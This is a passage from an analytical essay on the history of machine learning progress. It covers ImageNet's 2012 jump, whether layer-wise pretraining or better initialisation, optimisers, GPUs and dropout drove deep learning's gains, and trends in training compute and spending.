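Measuring progress by percentage accuracy has misled people about this record. The blogger srconstantin (2017), in *more on progress in image recognition*, withdrew an earlier claim that progress was slowing, which had relied on percentage accuracy. On a logarithmic scale, the same ImageNet results formed roughly a straight line. Similarly, Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reported "steeply diminishing progress in terms of percentage accuracy" in many areas of machine learning, a few months after AlexNet's win. A logarithmic scale is better for comparing years here, because only 16.4 points of error remained after 2012, so gains of 9.4 points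 a year could not have lasted two more years.

Part of the faster pace came from growing computing power and the effort that AlexNet's success attracted, not from a better method. The first three contests drew 21 teams in total. There were 24 in 2013 alone and 36 in 2014, nearly all of them using convolutional networks, so more people were trying more variations. The earlier pace also remains uncertain, because the estimate depends on the difference between the 2010 and 2011 winners. But even if conventional methods had kept improving by 23 percent a year, as Xerox's did between those two contests, actual progress from 2012 to 2015 would have been considerably faster.

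The contest's localization task, in which a program must also draw a box around the object, shows a similar pattern with different timing. The winning error fell from 42.5 percent in 2011 to 34.2 percent in 2012, when AlexNet won this task too, then to 25.3 percent by 2014 and 9 percent in 2015. On the logarithmic scale, the 2015 drop is a discontinuity of 5.0 years, a little larger than AlexNet's on the main task. Several large gains on different tasks over a few years are what one would expect from a new method that researchers were still learning to use.

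Over the same period, programs went most of the way from casual to practised human performance. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts had five people try the task without training. They got between 74 and 89 percent of the images right, with a median of 81. The 2011 winner, at 74.2 percent, was level with the worst of them, and AlexNet, at 83.6 percent, was slightly better than the median. The better of two annotators who had studied the categories got 94.9 percent right, which programs beat in 2015. The five untrained people are a rough standard, because they were friends of the researchers and worked only until they lost patience. Still, anyone comparing the programs with people would have seen them go from poor to expert in four years.

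### Older benchmarks

Pascal VOC, a contest that began in 2005, has a longer record and should give a better idea of the pace before 2012. By 2010 it had 20 categories and about 20,000 images. It included a detection task, in which a program has to find every object of each kind and draw a box around it. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* has charts showing that Pascal VOC classification improved from 2009 onwards, while progress on detection was slow in 2011 and scores for some kinds of object got worse. This is weak evidence that hand-designed features were nearing their limits on detection, the harder task.

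Large gains in detection also followed the arrival of deep networks, which came later than in classification. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) introduced R-CNN, the method that brought deep networks to Pascal VOC. Detection scores use average precision, which rewards a program for finding objects and penalises false alarms. On the 2007 Pascal VOC images, R-CNN scored 58.5 percent. Its successors reached 70.0 and then 73.2 percent in 2015, according to *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019).

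ImageNet's detection task began only in 2013, and that year's winner still relied mainly on hand-designed colour features, using a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. It scored 22.6 percent, while the 2014 winner scored 43.9 percent with a deep network. Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that the additional training data available in 2014 accounted for only a few points of the difference. Computer vision as a whole therefore did not jump in October 2012, because deep networks did not lead in detection, one of its central tasks, until more than a year later.

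Older image collections are also too small to test deep networks well. Caltech 101, a standard benchmark from 2004, has 101 categories, and researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 images of each, or about 3,000 images at most, compared with 1.2 million for ImageNet. A network with 60 million weights would have overfitted badly if trained on those images alone. Networks eventually did well on small collections after first learning their features from ImageNet. So we couldn't tell from a flat record on Caltech or Pascal VOC before 2012 whether networks were improving.

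### What deep networks had already won

By 2012, deep networks had been winning contests for several years on tasks that attracted less attention. In 2009 a system that combined a convolutional network with SVMs won three contests for spotting human actions in surveillance video. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA won a traffic sign contest in San Jose. They trained several convolutional networks on graphics processors and averaged their outputs, reaching an error rate of 0.56 percent. Human test subjects made about twice as many errors, the best rival network three times as many, and the best method without a neural network six times as many.

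Proportionally, that was a bigger win over conventional methods than AlexNet's, since the ImageNet runner-up made only 1.6 times as many errors as AlexNet. But the images measured only 48 by 48 pixels, compared with 256 by 256 for AlexNet, and road signs are designed to be easy to recognise. Networks had also taken the top two places in the qualifying round a few months earlier, with error rates of 1.02 and 1.03 percent, so the final extended a lead they already had. The discontinuity formula can't be used here because a single contest provides no earlier trend.

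On MNIST, where Cireşan's group also held the record, the lowest error rate fell from 0.40 percent in 2003 to 0.35 percent in 2010, or about 0.007 points a year. By 2012 the group had reduced it to about 0.2 percent. That was 21 years of progress at the earlier rate in two years, which put the record about 19 years ahead of its trend and would count as a moderate discontinuity if it came in one step. Up to 2009, there had been no such jump in an older measure. However, the improvement amounts to only about 15 fewer misclassified digits in ten thousand.

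These wins suggest that the leap in the ImageNet record was at least partly a crossover. The record contains no deep networks from 2010 or 2011, so we can only guess their error rates by extending the later trend backwards. From 2012 to 2017, the winning error fell by an average of 33 percent a year. If networks had already been improving at that rate, one would have had an error of about 36 percent in 2010, far behind the winner, and about 24 percent in 2011, just ahead of Xerox. It would then have reached 16.4 percent in 2012 with no jump in the networks' own progress.

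If networks had been improving more slowly than that, one could have won in 2011 by a wider margin. A network would have lost that year only if its error rate then fell by more than 36 percent before the 2012 contest. A drop that large is not impossible. In a 2013 email that *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reprints, LeCun wrote that the Toronto team could train a model in about a week and spent eight months trying ways to improve it. Such an intense effort could have produced several years' worth of ordinary progress in one. Without results from the team's early attempts, we can't tell how much of the gap came from rapid improvement and how much from networks entering the contest late.

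### Why the win persuaded vision researchers

LeCun wrote in the same email that "the entire CV community was stunned", although he considered the winning method his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. Most computer-vision researchers changed their minds about such networks only after ImageNet, even though papers on them had been available since 1989 and the traffic sign result was a year old.

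Jitendra Malik, one of the sceptics, traces this to the choice of test. Mainstream vision researchers did not believe that neural networks could compete with the features they had designed by hand, and Malik recalls telling Hinton that only results on the real-world images the field used would convince them. ImageNet met that condition. The organisers kept the answers to the test images hidden, and leading vision groups from Oxford, Amsterdam, Tokyo and Xerox had entered the same contest with their best conventional systems.

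The result did not settle the matter at once. Malik, who was at the October 2012 workshop where the Toronto team presented it, remembers that everyone was impressed but that people argued about how far it would generalise. They questioned whether it would carry over from labelling whole images to finding objects within them, and whether other groups could reproduce it or it depended on some fragile combination of settings. People also still worried that training would get stuck in a poor solution.

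The next two contests resolved most of this. In 2013 nine teams had error rates below AlexNet's 16.4 percent, so the result was clearly reproducible. Oxford's team, which had scored 27.0 percent in 2012 with hand-designed features, scored 7.3 percent in 2014 with networks of up to 19 layers. R-CNN applied the approach to detection, and Malik was on the Berkeley team that entered it in the 2014 contest. Nobody had convincingly proved that training would find good solutions rather than get stuck, but students and company engineers were getting good results with it in many settings, and Malik was content to leave the explanation to the theorists.

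## Did pretraining cause the gains, or did hardware, data and better training?

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest without layer-wise pretraining, so the 2006 method did not directly cause the best-known deep learning result. Pretraining did lower error rates on smaller tasks, partly by making networks easier to train and partly by helping them generalise better. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers found that better starting weights, a different kind of unit, more training data and faster chips could provide most of the same benefit. Pretraining may have mattered more for drawing researchers back to deep networks, some of whom then found ways to train them without it.

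### Easier training or better generalisation?

Pretraining could lower the test error in two ways. It might help optimisation by starting the network at a point from which backpropagation can reach a lower training error. Or it might act as regularisation, steering the network towards solutions that fit the training examples no better, and perhaps worse, but work better on new ones. To tell the two apart, Erhan and colleagues compared training errors as well as test errors, using months of processor time.

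Researchers trained networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, from as many as 400 random starts. For pretraining they used restricted Boltzmann machines or denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore images with some pixels blanked out. Without pretraining, test error rose beyond two hidden layers, results varied more between starts, and five-layer networks failed to train. With pretraining, test error fell steadily up to four layers and rose at five.

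They also checked a simpler explanation, that pretraining helps only by making the weights larger. They recorded the spread of the pretrained weights in each layer, then drew new weights at random with the same spread. These matched the pretrained weights in size but had none of the patterns learned during pretraining.

| Starting weights | Test error, one hidden layer (%) | Test error, two hidden layers (%) |
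|---|---|---|
| Small random weights | 1.81 | 1.77 |
| Random weights with the pretrained spread | 1.94 | 1.69 |
| Pretrained weights | 1.41 | 1.37 |

Pretraining prevented 40 errors per 10,000 digits with either one or two hidden layers, so at these depths the gain had little to do with making extra layers trainable. The gain grew in deeper networks, where training from random weights became unreliable. Giving random starting weights the same spread as pretrained ones prevented only eight errors per 10,000 with two layers, which is within the variation between runs, and made the one-layer network worse.

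Most of the other MNIST experiments supported regularisation as the explanation. In the larger networks with several layers, pretraining raised the training error but lowered the test error. It helped networks with wide layers and hurt those with narrow ones, as expected if pretraining restricts what a network can learn, because narrow networks are already restricted. Bengio's group had earlier found evidence for the other explanation, better optimisation. When they limited the top hidden layer to 20 units to keep it from memorising the training set, pretraining lowered the training error. But they had stopped training early. When Erhan and colleagues ran the same experiment for longer, the pretrained networks had a higher training error and still did better on the test.

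Ordinary regularisers become less useful as the training set grows, because a network that never sees the same example twice has little chance to overfit. To test whether this was true of pretraining, Erhan and colleagues trained networks on ten million digits generated by distorting MNIST images, and found that the benefit of pretraining did not shrink. The pretrained network also made fewer errors on its training examples, which supports the optimisation explanation.

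To reconcile these results, they proposed that as training proceeds, the weights grow and the error landscape around the network becomes more rugged, trapping the network in a region that the earliest examples largely determine. On this account, pretraining starts the network in a better region, and later data can't make up for a worse start. To test this, they replaced one million of the ten million examples at a time. Replacing the earliest examples changed the trained network more than replacing those in the middle did, and pretraining reduced this sensitivity. The idea is plausible, but they used only one random start per network in the main ten-million-digit comparison, and they acknowledged that different data might have led to different conclusions.

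### Better starting weights

These comparisons had a weak baseline. The ordinary networks used sigmoid units and small random starting weights. That same year, Glorot and Bengio, two members of the same Montreal lab, studied what goes wrong when a deep network trains without pretraining and found that this combination worked poorly (*Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, 2010).

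The usual rule was to draw each weight at random from the range −1/√n to 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. A weight drawn this way has a variance of 1/(3n). At the start of training, units with a symmetric curve pass on their sums almost unchanged, so each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by

n × 1/(3n) = 1/3

After five layers, only 1/243 of the variance is left, and the signal has shrunk to about a sixteenth of its original size. The error signal shrinks in the same way as it passes back through the layers.

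To keep the forward signal steady, the variance of the weights should be 1/n for the layer below. To keep the backward signal steady, it should be 1/m, where m is the number of units in the layer above. Glorot and Bengio compromised on 2/(n + m), which means drawing weights from the range

−√(6/(n + m)) to √(6/(n + m))

When all layers are the same size, the whole remedy is to make the starting weights 1.73 times as large. For two layers of 1,000 units each, their limits change from ±0.032 to ±0.055.

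Sigmoid units had a further problem. Early in training, the top hidden layer carries almost no useful information, because the layers below it are still random. The quickest way to reduce the network's error is to push that layer's outputs towards zero, so that they barely affect the prediction. A sigmoid's curve is flat where its output is near zero, so hardly any error signal then reaches the layers below. In one network with five hidden layers, the top layer stayed in this state throughout training. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is also S-shaped but runs from −1 to 1, so it is steepest at zero and the signal can pass.

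The table gives test errors in percent for networks with five hidden layers, all without pretraining.

| Task | Sigmoid, old weights | Tanh, old weights | Tanh, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of geometric shapes | 82.61 | 27.15 | 15.60 |
| MNIST | 2.21 | 1.76 | 1.64 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 57.28 | 55.9 | 52.92 |
| Small grey ImageNet photographs | 70.66 | 70.58 | 68.57 |

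On the shapes task, the sigmoid network did little better than guessing among the nine possible answers, while tanh with larger starting weights got five out of six right. The gains on the other tasks were much smaller. Glorot and Bengio concluded that these changes removed much but not all of the difference between ordinary and pretrained networks. Their best error rate on MNIST was still above Erhan and colleagues' 1.37 percent with pretraining, though the two set-ups differed.

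### A better optimiser

*Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010) kept the network and changed how training moves through the error landscape. If that landscape contains a long, narrow valley that curves 10,000 times more sharply across than along, ordinary gradient descent has to use the same step size in both directions, small enough not to bounce up the steep sides. Even the largest safe step covers only 0.02 percent of the remaining distance along the valley floor, so getting halfway takes about 3,500 steps. Someone watching the error would think the network was stuck in a hollow.

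Newton's method avoids this by dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so it takes long steps where the ground is nearly straight. The difficulty is that curvature involves every pair of weights. The MNIST autoencoder has about 2.8 million weights, so a complete table of curvatures, called the Hessian, would have about eight trillion entries. Martens's program never writes this table out. For any direction d, it can find the effect of the curvature by comparing the gradient g at two nearby points:

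Hd ≈ (g(θ + εd) − g(θ)) ÷ ε

Here H is the Hessian, θ is the current weights and ε is a very small number. The program uses a series of these products to work out a good step.

Martens tried this on the autoencoders that Hinton and Salakhutdinov had used to show that pretraining was necessary. The figures are average squared errors on test images.

| Task | Pretraining, then the 2006 fine-tuning | Random start, new optimiser | Pretraining, then new optimiser |
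|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curves | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MNIST | 2.72 | 2.78 | 2.46 |
| MNIST, with a penalty on large weights | 2.61 | 2.55 | 2.28 |

On the curves task, the new optimiser started from random weights and reached a quarter of the pretrained network's error. Earlier, a network without pretraining had learned only to output the average image on this task. A better optimiser was therefore enough to solve it without pretraining. On MNIST, the new method had slightly lower error than pretraining only when it used the penalty.

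The last column helps answer the question that Erhan and colleagues left open. On MNIST without the penalty, the new optimiser reached almost the same training error from random weights as from pretrained ones (1.64 and 1.63), but the pretrained network had a clearly lower test error. Once the optimiser was strong enough, pretraining no longer helped the network fit its training data, but it still helped the network generalise. Both explanations were therefore right for the networks of 2006, and replacing pretraining required a separate substitute for each benefit.

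### Distorted digits and a graphics card

More data can replace pretraining's help with generalisation. In the same year, Cireşan and colleagues asked why nobody had trained a big ordinary network on MNIST for longer. One reason was that training would have taken weeks or months on a standard processor. They used a graphics card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times faster. Before every pass through the data, their program rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 training digits in new ways, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

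| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44 |

The best network would have needed about six months to train at a fortieth of the speed. Cireşan and colleagues noted that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, and concluded that this "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

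Their table does not establish that much, because it varies only the size of the network. Every network in it was trained on the graphics card with distorted digits. Simard and colleagues had already used similar distortions in 2003 to cut the error of a network with one hidden layer from 1.6 to 0.7 percent. Lowering it further to 0.35 percent took a larger and deeper network, which the graphics card made practical. By this rough division, the distortions account for 90 of the 125 errors removed per ten thousand digits, and size and depth account for 35. The distortions were based on an idea about how handwriting varies, and faster hardware let researchers make more use of that idea.

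Cireşan's group also benefited from good starting conditions. It used a version of the tanh function and starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05, very close to what Glorot and Bengio's formula gives for layers of 1,000 units. Its network misclassified only four fewer digits than the earlier record holder, a partly pretrained network with an error rate of 0.39 percent. That difference is well within chance, although the group called it significant. The experiment shows that an ordinary deep network could match the best pretrained one on MNIST when it had enough distorted training images and computing time.

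### Rectified units, dropout and AlexNet

By 2012, researchers had two further techniques. One was the rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 when its input is positive, whereas a sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25. Rectified linear units with positive inputs therefore don't weaken the error signal, though the weights still can. In 2011, Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio reported that networks of these units could do as well without pretraining as with it, provided they had plenty of labelled data.

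Dropout, a regulariser that Hinton's group introduced in 2012, switches off a random half of the hidden units for each training example, so no unit can rely on particular others being present. On MNIST, with no knowledge of images built in, dropout on hidden units and pixels reduced an ordinary network's errors from 160 to about 110. Dropout on the hidden units of a pretrained deep belief network reduced errors from 118 to 92, so pretraining still helped on this restricted task.

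In speech recognition, pretraining was already a minor part of the method. It contributed less than one percentage point to the 2011 network's lead on Switchboard.

AlexNet combined rectified units and dropout with 1.2 million labelled photographs, and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported tests of several of its parts:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified units in place of tanh, in a small test network | Same training error reached six times faster |
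| Averaging the predictions of five networks | Top-5 error 1.8 points lower |
| Twice as many feature detectors, split across two graphics cards | 1.2 points lower |
| Scaling down a unit's output when neighbouring detectors respond strongly | 1.2 points lower |
| Letting neighbouring summary regions overlap | 0.3 points lower |

Even if the four reductions in error added up, they would come to 4.5 points, less than half of AlexNet's lead over the runner-up. The tests leave out some of AlexNet's most important parts. Krizhevsky and his colleagues gave no error rate for the network without dropout, or without the shifted and mirrored copies of photographs that enlarged its training set, but they reported that it overfitted substantially when either was removed. Depth mattered too, since removing any middle layer raised top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, by about two points.

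Hardware limited all of this. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. If each card was 40 times as fast as a processor, as Cireşan's group had found for its own network, the same run on one processor would have taken more than a year. But graphics cards alone would not have been enough, because such a large network also needed a large image collection. The contributions can't be neatly divided, since each made the others more useful.

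### What pretraining still contributed

Krizhevsky and his colleagues left out pretraining to keep their experiments simple, but they still expected it to help, especially if networks grew faster than the supply of labelled data.

Theoretical work also supported the idea that pretraining helps optimisation. In 2013, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli at Stanford worked out exactly how learning proceeds in deep networks whose units are linear, so that each output is just a weighted sum. They found that some starting weights let a very deep network learn with only a fixed delay compared with a shallow one, however many layers it has. Pretraining can find such weights if the data meet certain conditions, while ordinary random weights lack this property even when suitably scaled. But random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a signal without stretching it, work equally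 well as starting weights and take less computation than pretraining.

A stronger argument for pretraining's importance is that it got people working on deep networks again. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton argued this in their 2015 review, and three papers from 2010 support it. All three took the success of pretraining as their starting point, though their results made it less necessary. Glorot and Bengio set out to explain why networks without pretraining did so much worse. Martens used Hinton and Salakhutdinov's test problems. Even Cireşan and colleagues, from Schmidhuber's institute, presented their network as a test of whether pretraining and other complications were necessary.

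Convolutional networks had worked without pretraining since 1989, and graphics cards became much easier to program in 2007, when Nvidia released a general programming language for them. Even without pretraining, someone would probably have trained a large convolutional network on a large image collection before long. Pretraining may have brought that forward by a few years, but there is no way to measure by how many.

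### What became of the method

By 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton considered pretraining necessary only for small sets of labelled data. Even for those, a network could instead learn first from ImageNet's labelled photographs and then adapt to the smaller task. New designs also made it possible to train very deep networks from random weights, and hardly anyone now trains a network one layer at a time. Among these designs, batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training, and residual connections let a signal skip layers. The winner of the 2015 ImageNet contest used both and had up to 152 layers.

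Pretraining for today's language models differs from the pretraining of 2006. Backpropagation trains all the layers together to predict the next piece of a text, and nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answer. The model acquires most of its knowledge this way, and a later stage adjusts it to follow instructions or carry out particular tasks. In 2006, pretraining only supplied starting weights for a network that would then learn from labels.

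Both methods learn from plentiful unlabelled data before learning from scarce labelled data, an order Hinton argued for in 2007. The later success of language models supports that part of his argument, but not his layer-by-layer procedure.

### Methods or scale?

Cireşan and colleagues gave hardware more credit than algorithms, and researchers now have the same argument about language models, with much better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. On those figures, compute and algorithms contribute similar amounts. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models and found that compute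 explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, while better methods mattered more for improving small models.

Such estimates usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. It measured a new algorithm's advantage as a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old one achieves with C. If f is constant, the algorithm and the scale contribute separately. If f grows with C, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from using more compute.

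Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models and compared the transformer with the older LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Most other improvements they tested reduced compute by the same proportion at every model size, and together by less than a factor of ten. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimated that improvements since 2012 had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that reduction came from switching to transformers and from dividing compute better between model size and the amount of training text, two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

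Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the pattern might not hold at the scales that matter. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as established that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales.

Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data quality. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They caution that a design's main value may be letting researchers use more compute, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

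No one has run an equivalent experiment on the networks of 2006 to 2012, but the results from those years are consistent with depth helping more at larger scale. On MNIST in 2005, adding a second hidden layer removed only a few errors per ten thousand digits. On Switchboard in 2011, with 309 hours of speech and a graphics processor, using seven hidden layers instead of one very wide one lowered the word error rate by five or six points, depending on the test set. If the value of depth did grow with data and compute, there is no single share of the gains due to hardware, because the share depends on the scale at which one compares the methods. That growth would also explain why sensible researchers saw little promise in deep networks for so long, since, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an improvement of this kind can look modest, or even harmful, in experiments that are too small.

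## Did progress speed up afterwards?

Training compute began to grow faster, doubling about every six months after 2010 compared with about every 21 months before. It is less clear whether accuracy sped up as broadly. Image recognition improved much faster after 2012, but error rates on telephone speech fell no faster after 2011 than between 2002 and 2004, and nobody kept a general index of AI capability in those years. Such an index now exists, and it shows a comparable change of pace in 2024.

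### Telling a step from a change of slope

The usual test fits one straight line to a record, then fits two, and asks whether the second line earns its keep. With a break at time τ, the two-line model is

y = a + bt + D × (s + c(t − τ))

where D is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The size of the step is s, and c is the change in slope. Here are two invented records that start alike and finish one point apart:

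| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 29 |
| Record B | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 26 | 28 |

In both records, the best-fit line through the first four years rises by 1.6 points a year. In record B, the line through the last four years has the same slope but lies 6.6 points higher, a step equal to about four years of earlier progress. In record A, the line through the last four years rises by 3.6 points a year and meets the first line at year 4.2, between the two halves of the record, so the slope changes without a step. AI Impacts' discontinuity formula gives a discontinuity of only 0.8 years for record A's gain in year 5.

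Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test has to charge for the extra freedom. A common way is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, for which lower is better:

BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of values the fit can adjust, and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. For record A, two lines are clearly a better model than one. One line has an RSS of 10.6 and a BIC of 6.4, while two lines have an RSS of 0.4 and a BIC of −13.6, even after counting the date of the break as a fifth adjustable value.

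The date of the break is much less certain than the break itself. Moving it from after year 4 to after year 3 raises the RSS only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.47. There may also not have been a break at all, because a smooth curve of the form a + bt + ct² has a BIC of −10.0, which is not much worse than that of the two lines. We can therefore tell from these eight points that progress sped up, but not whether it did so all at once.

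### Accuracy before and around 2012

Any test of whether progress sped up depends on the scale, because progress that slows on one measure is always accelerating on some other. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* gives the example of chess. If a program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its rating rises in a straight line.

For machine learning, Grace's 2013 survey found that progress in percentage accuracy was mostly slowing, with faster gains in some vision tasks. A logarithmic scale removes the apparent slowdown on ImageNet, but not on every task. One exception is parsing, the task of working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The survey lists accuracies of 60 to 77 percent in 1989, 90 percent in 1992 and 93.2 percent in 2008. Starting from the best 1989 result, errors fell by about 24 percent a year for three years and then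 by about 2.4 percent a year for sixteen. The tests were not identical, so the exact rates mean little, but differences between the tests are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

Researchers in the field had the same impression. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told Grace's colleague Chris Hallquist that commonly an almost trivial method gets fairly good results, some easy improvements follow, a great deal of data and tuning adds a little more, "and then things get really tough". His example was a 1979 program that extracted facts from newspaper stories with about 40 percent accuracy. Systems doing that task 35 years later were in the mid-60s, though Davis warned that the two figures were not comparable. He also noted startling exceptions, including Hinton's recent win, though he placed it at Pascal VOC instead of ImageNet.

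In 2012, the speech researcher Roger Moore thought that error rates on conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20 to 50 percent. Four years later, Microsoft's deep network had an error rate of 5.8 percent on Switchboard. His mistake suggests that specialists who had watched error rates plateau for years did not expect them to fall so far.

The survey came too early to show whether progress sped up, since most of its machine learning data stop by 2012. AI Impacts later added a note that the findings had not been updated and that machine learning was generally thought to have made more progress by 2017. The survey does show the earlier pace in the other fields it covers, such as chess, Go and factoring large numbers, where improvement was fairly smooth on a scale of several years. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades.

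### The break in training compute

Training compute has a longer record than any measure of accuracy and, unlike accuracy, isn't capped at 100 percent. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems published between 1952 and 2022. They chose systems that had advanced the state of the art and were also widely cited, historically important or in significant use. Their estimates should be accurate to within a factor of about two. To get 95 percent intervals, they refitted each trend 1,000 times on resampled data, multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two.

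| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2–31.3 |
| All | 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6–25.0 |
| All | 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 |
| All | 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.7 |
| Record-setting only | 1952–2009 | 10 | 19.9 | 14.4–30.4 |
| Record-setting only | 2009–2016 | 7 | 7.2 | 3.1–11.9 |

The intervals before and after the break do not overlap in any of these comparisons. A thousandfold increase took almost 18 years at the old pace and takes less than five at the new one. The early trend is based on only 19 systems over nearly six decades, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of three or four for the pace not to have changed.

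As in record A, the choice of break date has little effect on the slopes. Sevilla and colleagues got nearly the same doubling times with the break in 2010 as in 2012, and saw no noticeable jump at the transition. Their fitted lines don't rule one out, though. With the break in 2010, the later line starts about five times as high as the earlier one ends, equivalent to about four years of growth at the earlier rate. With the break in 2012, the gap is about thirtyfold, or eight years. Part of each gap is due to the time between the last system on one line and the first on the next, and individual systems are scattered widely around both lines.

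They preferred 2010 because AlexNet was less novel than its reputation suggests. Researchers had trained convolutional networks on graphics processors since at least 2006. In 2009 Raina and colleagues used graphics processors to train a deep belief network with 100 million weights, more than AlexNet had. Cireşan's group trained networks with nine hidden layers in 2010, and the leading speech laboratories had adopted deep networks before the 2012 ImageNet contest.

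The same dataset may also contain a real jump. In late 2015, starting with the Go program AlphaGo, a few companies began training systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the trend implied. Compute for these systems then doubled about every ten months, more slowly than for the rest. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that this was a separate trend, because they had picked out the large systems by eye and then chosen a cutoff that reproduced their selection. Moving the cutoff made little difference to the doubling time, which stayed between 10.3 and 11.6 months. An earlier OpenAI analysis of 15 systems had found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, while another analyst found one of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues thought such results conflicted because the analyses assumed a single trend and used few systems. Over short periods, a few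 exceptional systems can make growth look much faster or slower than it is.

The faster growth in training compute has lasted. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts it at 4.4 times a year since 2010 for notable models, close to the 4.3 times implied by a doubling time of 5.7 months. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

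Faster growth in compute would make accuracy improve faster if accuracy depends on the logarithm of the resources used in training. Two studies of broadcast news transcription, cited in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found this pattern for data, with each doubling of the training recordings removing about the same number of errors. If compute works the same way, shortening its doubling time from 21.3 months to 5.7 months makes the yearly gain 3.7 times as large, with no change in the gain from each doubling. On ImageNet, the share of errors removed each year rose by a similar factor, from 9 percent to an average of 40 percent. The match is only suggestive, since the 9 percent figure comes from a single pair of contests and many other things changed in those years.

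### Better methods or more money?

Until 2010, the compute used in machine learning grew at about the rate of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Researchers could keep up with that trend on a constant budget. After 2010 compute grew faster, so researchers had to find better-suited chips or spend more to keep up.

At first, much of the extra compute probably came from better chips. Between 2010 and 2016, compute doubled about every 5.3 months, which is roughly a 2,600-fold increase in five years. The old pace would have given a 7-fold increase, so the excess is a factor of about 360. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor sped up training about 20-fold in Dahl's work on Bing searches and 40-fold in Cireşan's on digits, so this switch could account for half to two thirds of the excess on a logarithmic scale.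 The calculation is rough, and at the slow end of the 95 percent interval for that period, a doubling every 8.5 months, the switch could account for all of the excess.

Graphics processors were not enough by themselves, because rival methods could use them too. According to Sevilla and colleagues, researchers had proposed them for machine learning by 2005, and one group trained support vector machines on them in 2008. Deep networks gained more than rival methods from being larger and training on more data. In the 2013 email that Grace reprinted, LeCun called AlexNet's win a success of "big data", achieved with very fast code for an established method that handles large datasets well.

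Large sums of money came after the results. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards, which a university group could afford. Google then bought the company Hinton had formed with his students and, according to LeCun, wanted it for the people. More teams joined the ImageNet contest. The very expensive training runs began with AlphaGo and its successors. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, at $35 million and that of the language model GPT-3, in 2020, at $4.6 million.

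However, funding for some parts of the field was already rising before deep networks succeeded. The US Department of Defense's yearly spending on biometrics, which includes face recognition, rose from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011. Grace lists this as a likely reason for greater effort on face recognition. Faster progress on any one benchmark may therefore be partly due to funding unrelated to a new method.

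By the 2020s, higher spending had become the main reason training compute was growing. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Together, these would increase compute 5.2-fold a year, which is about the same as the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from spending. Chip performance per dollar improves at almost exactly the rate at which training compute grew before 2010. So the new methods gave people a reason to use more compute, graphics processors supplied a large part of it for the first few years, and higher spending has since kept compute growing faster than better chips alone would allow.

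### A later speed-up with better data

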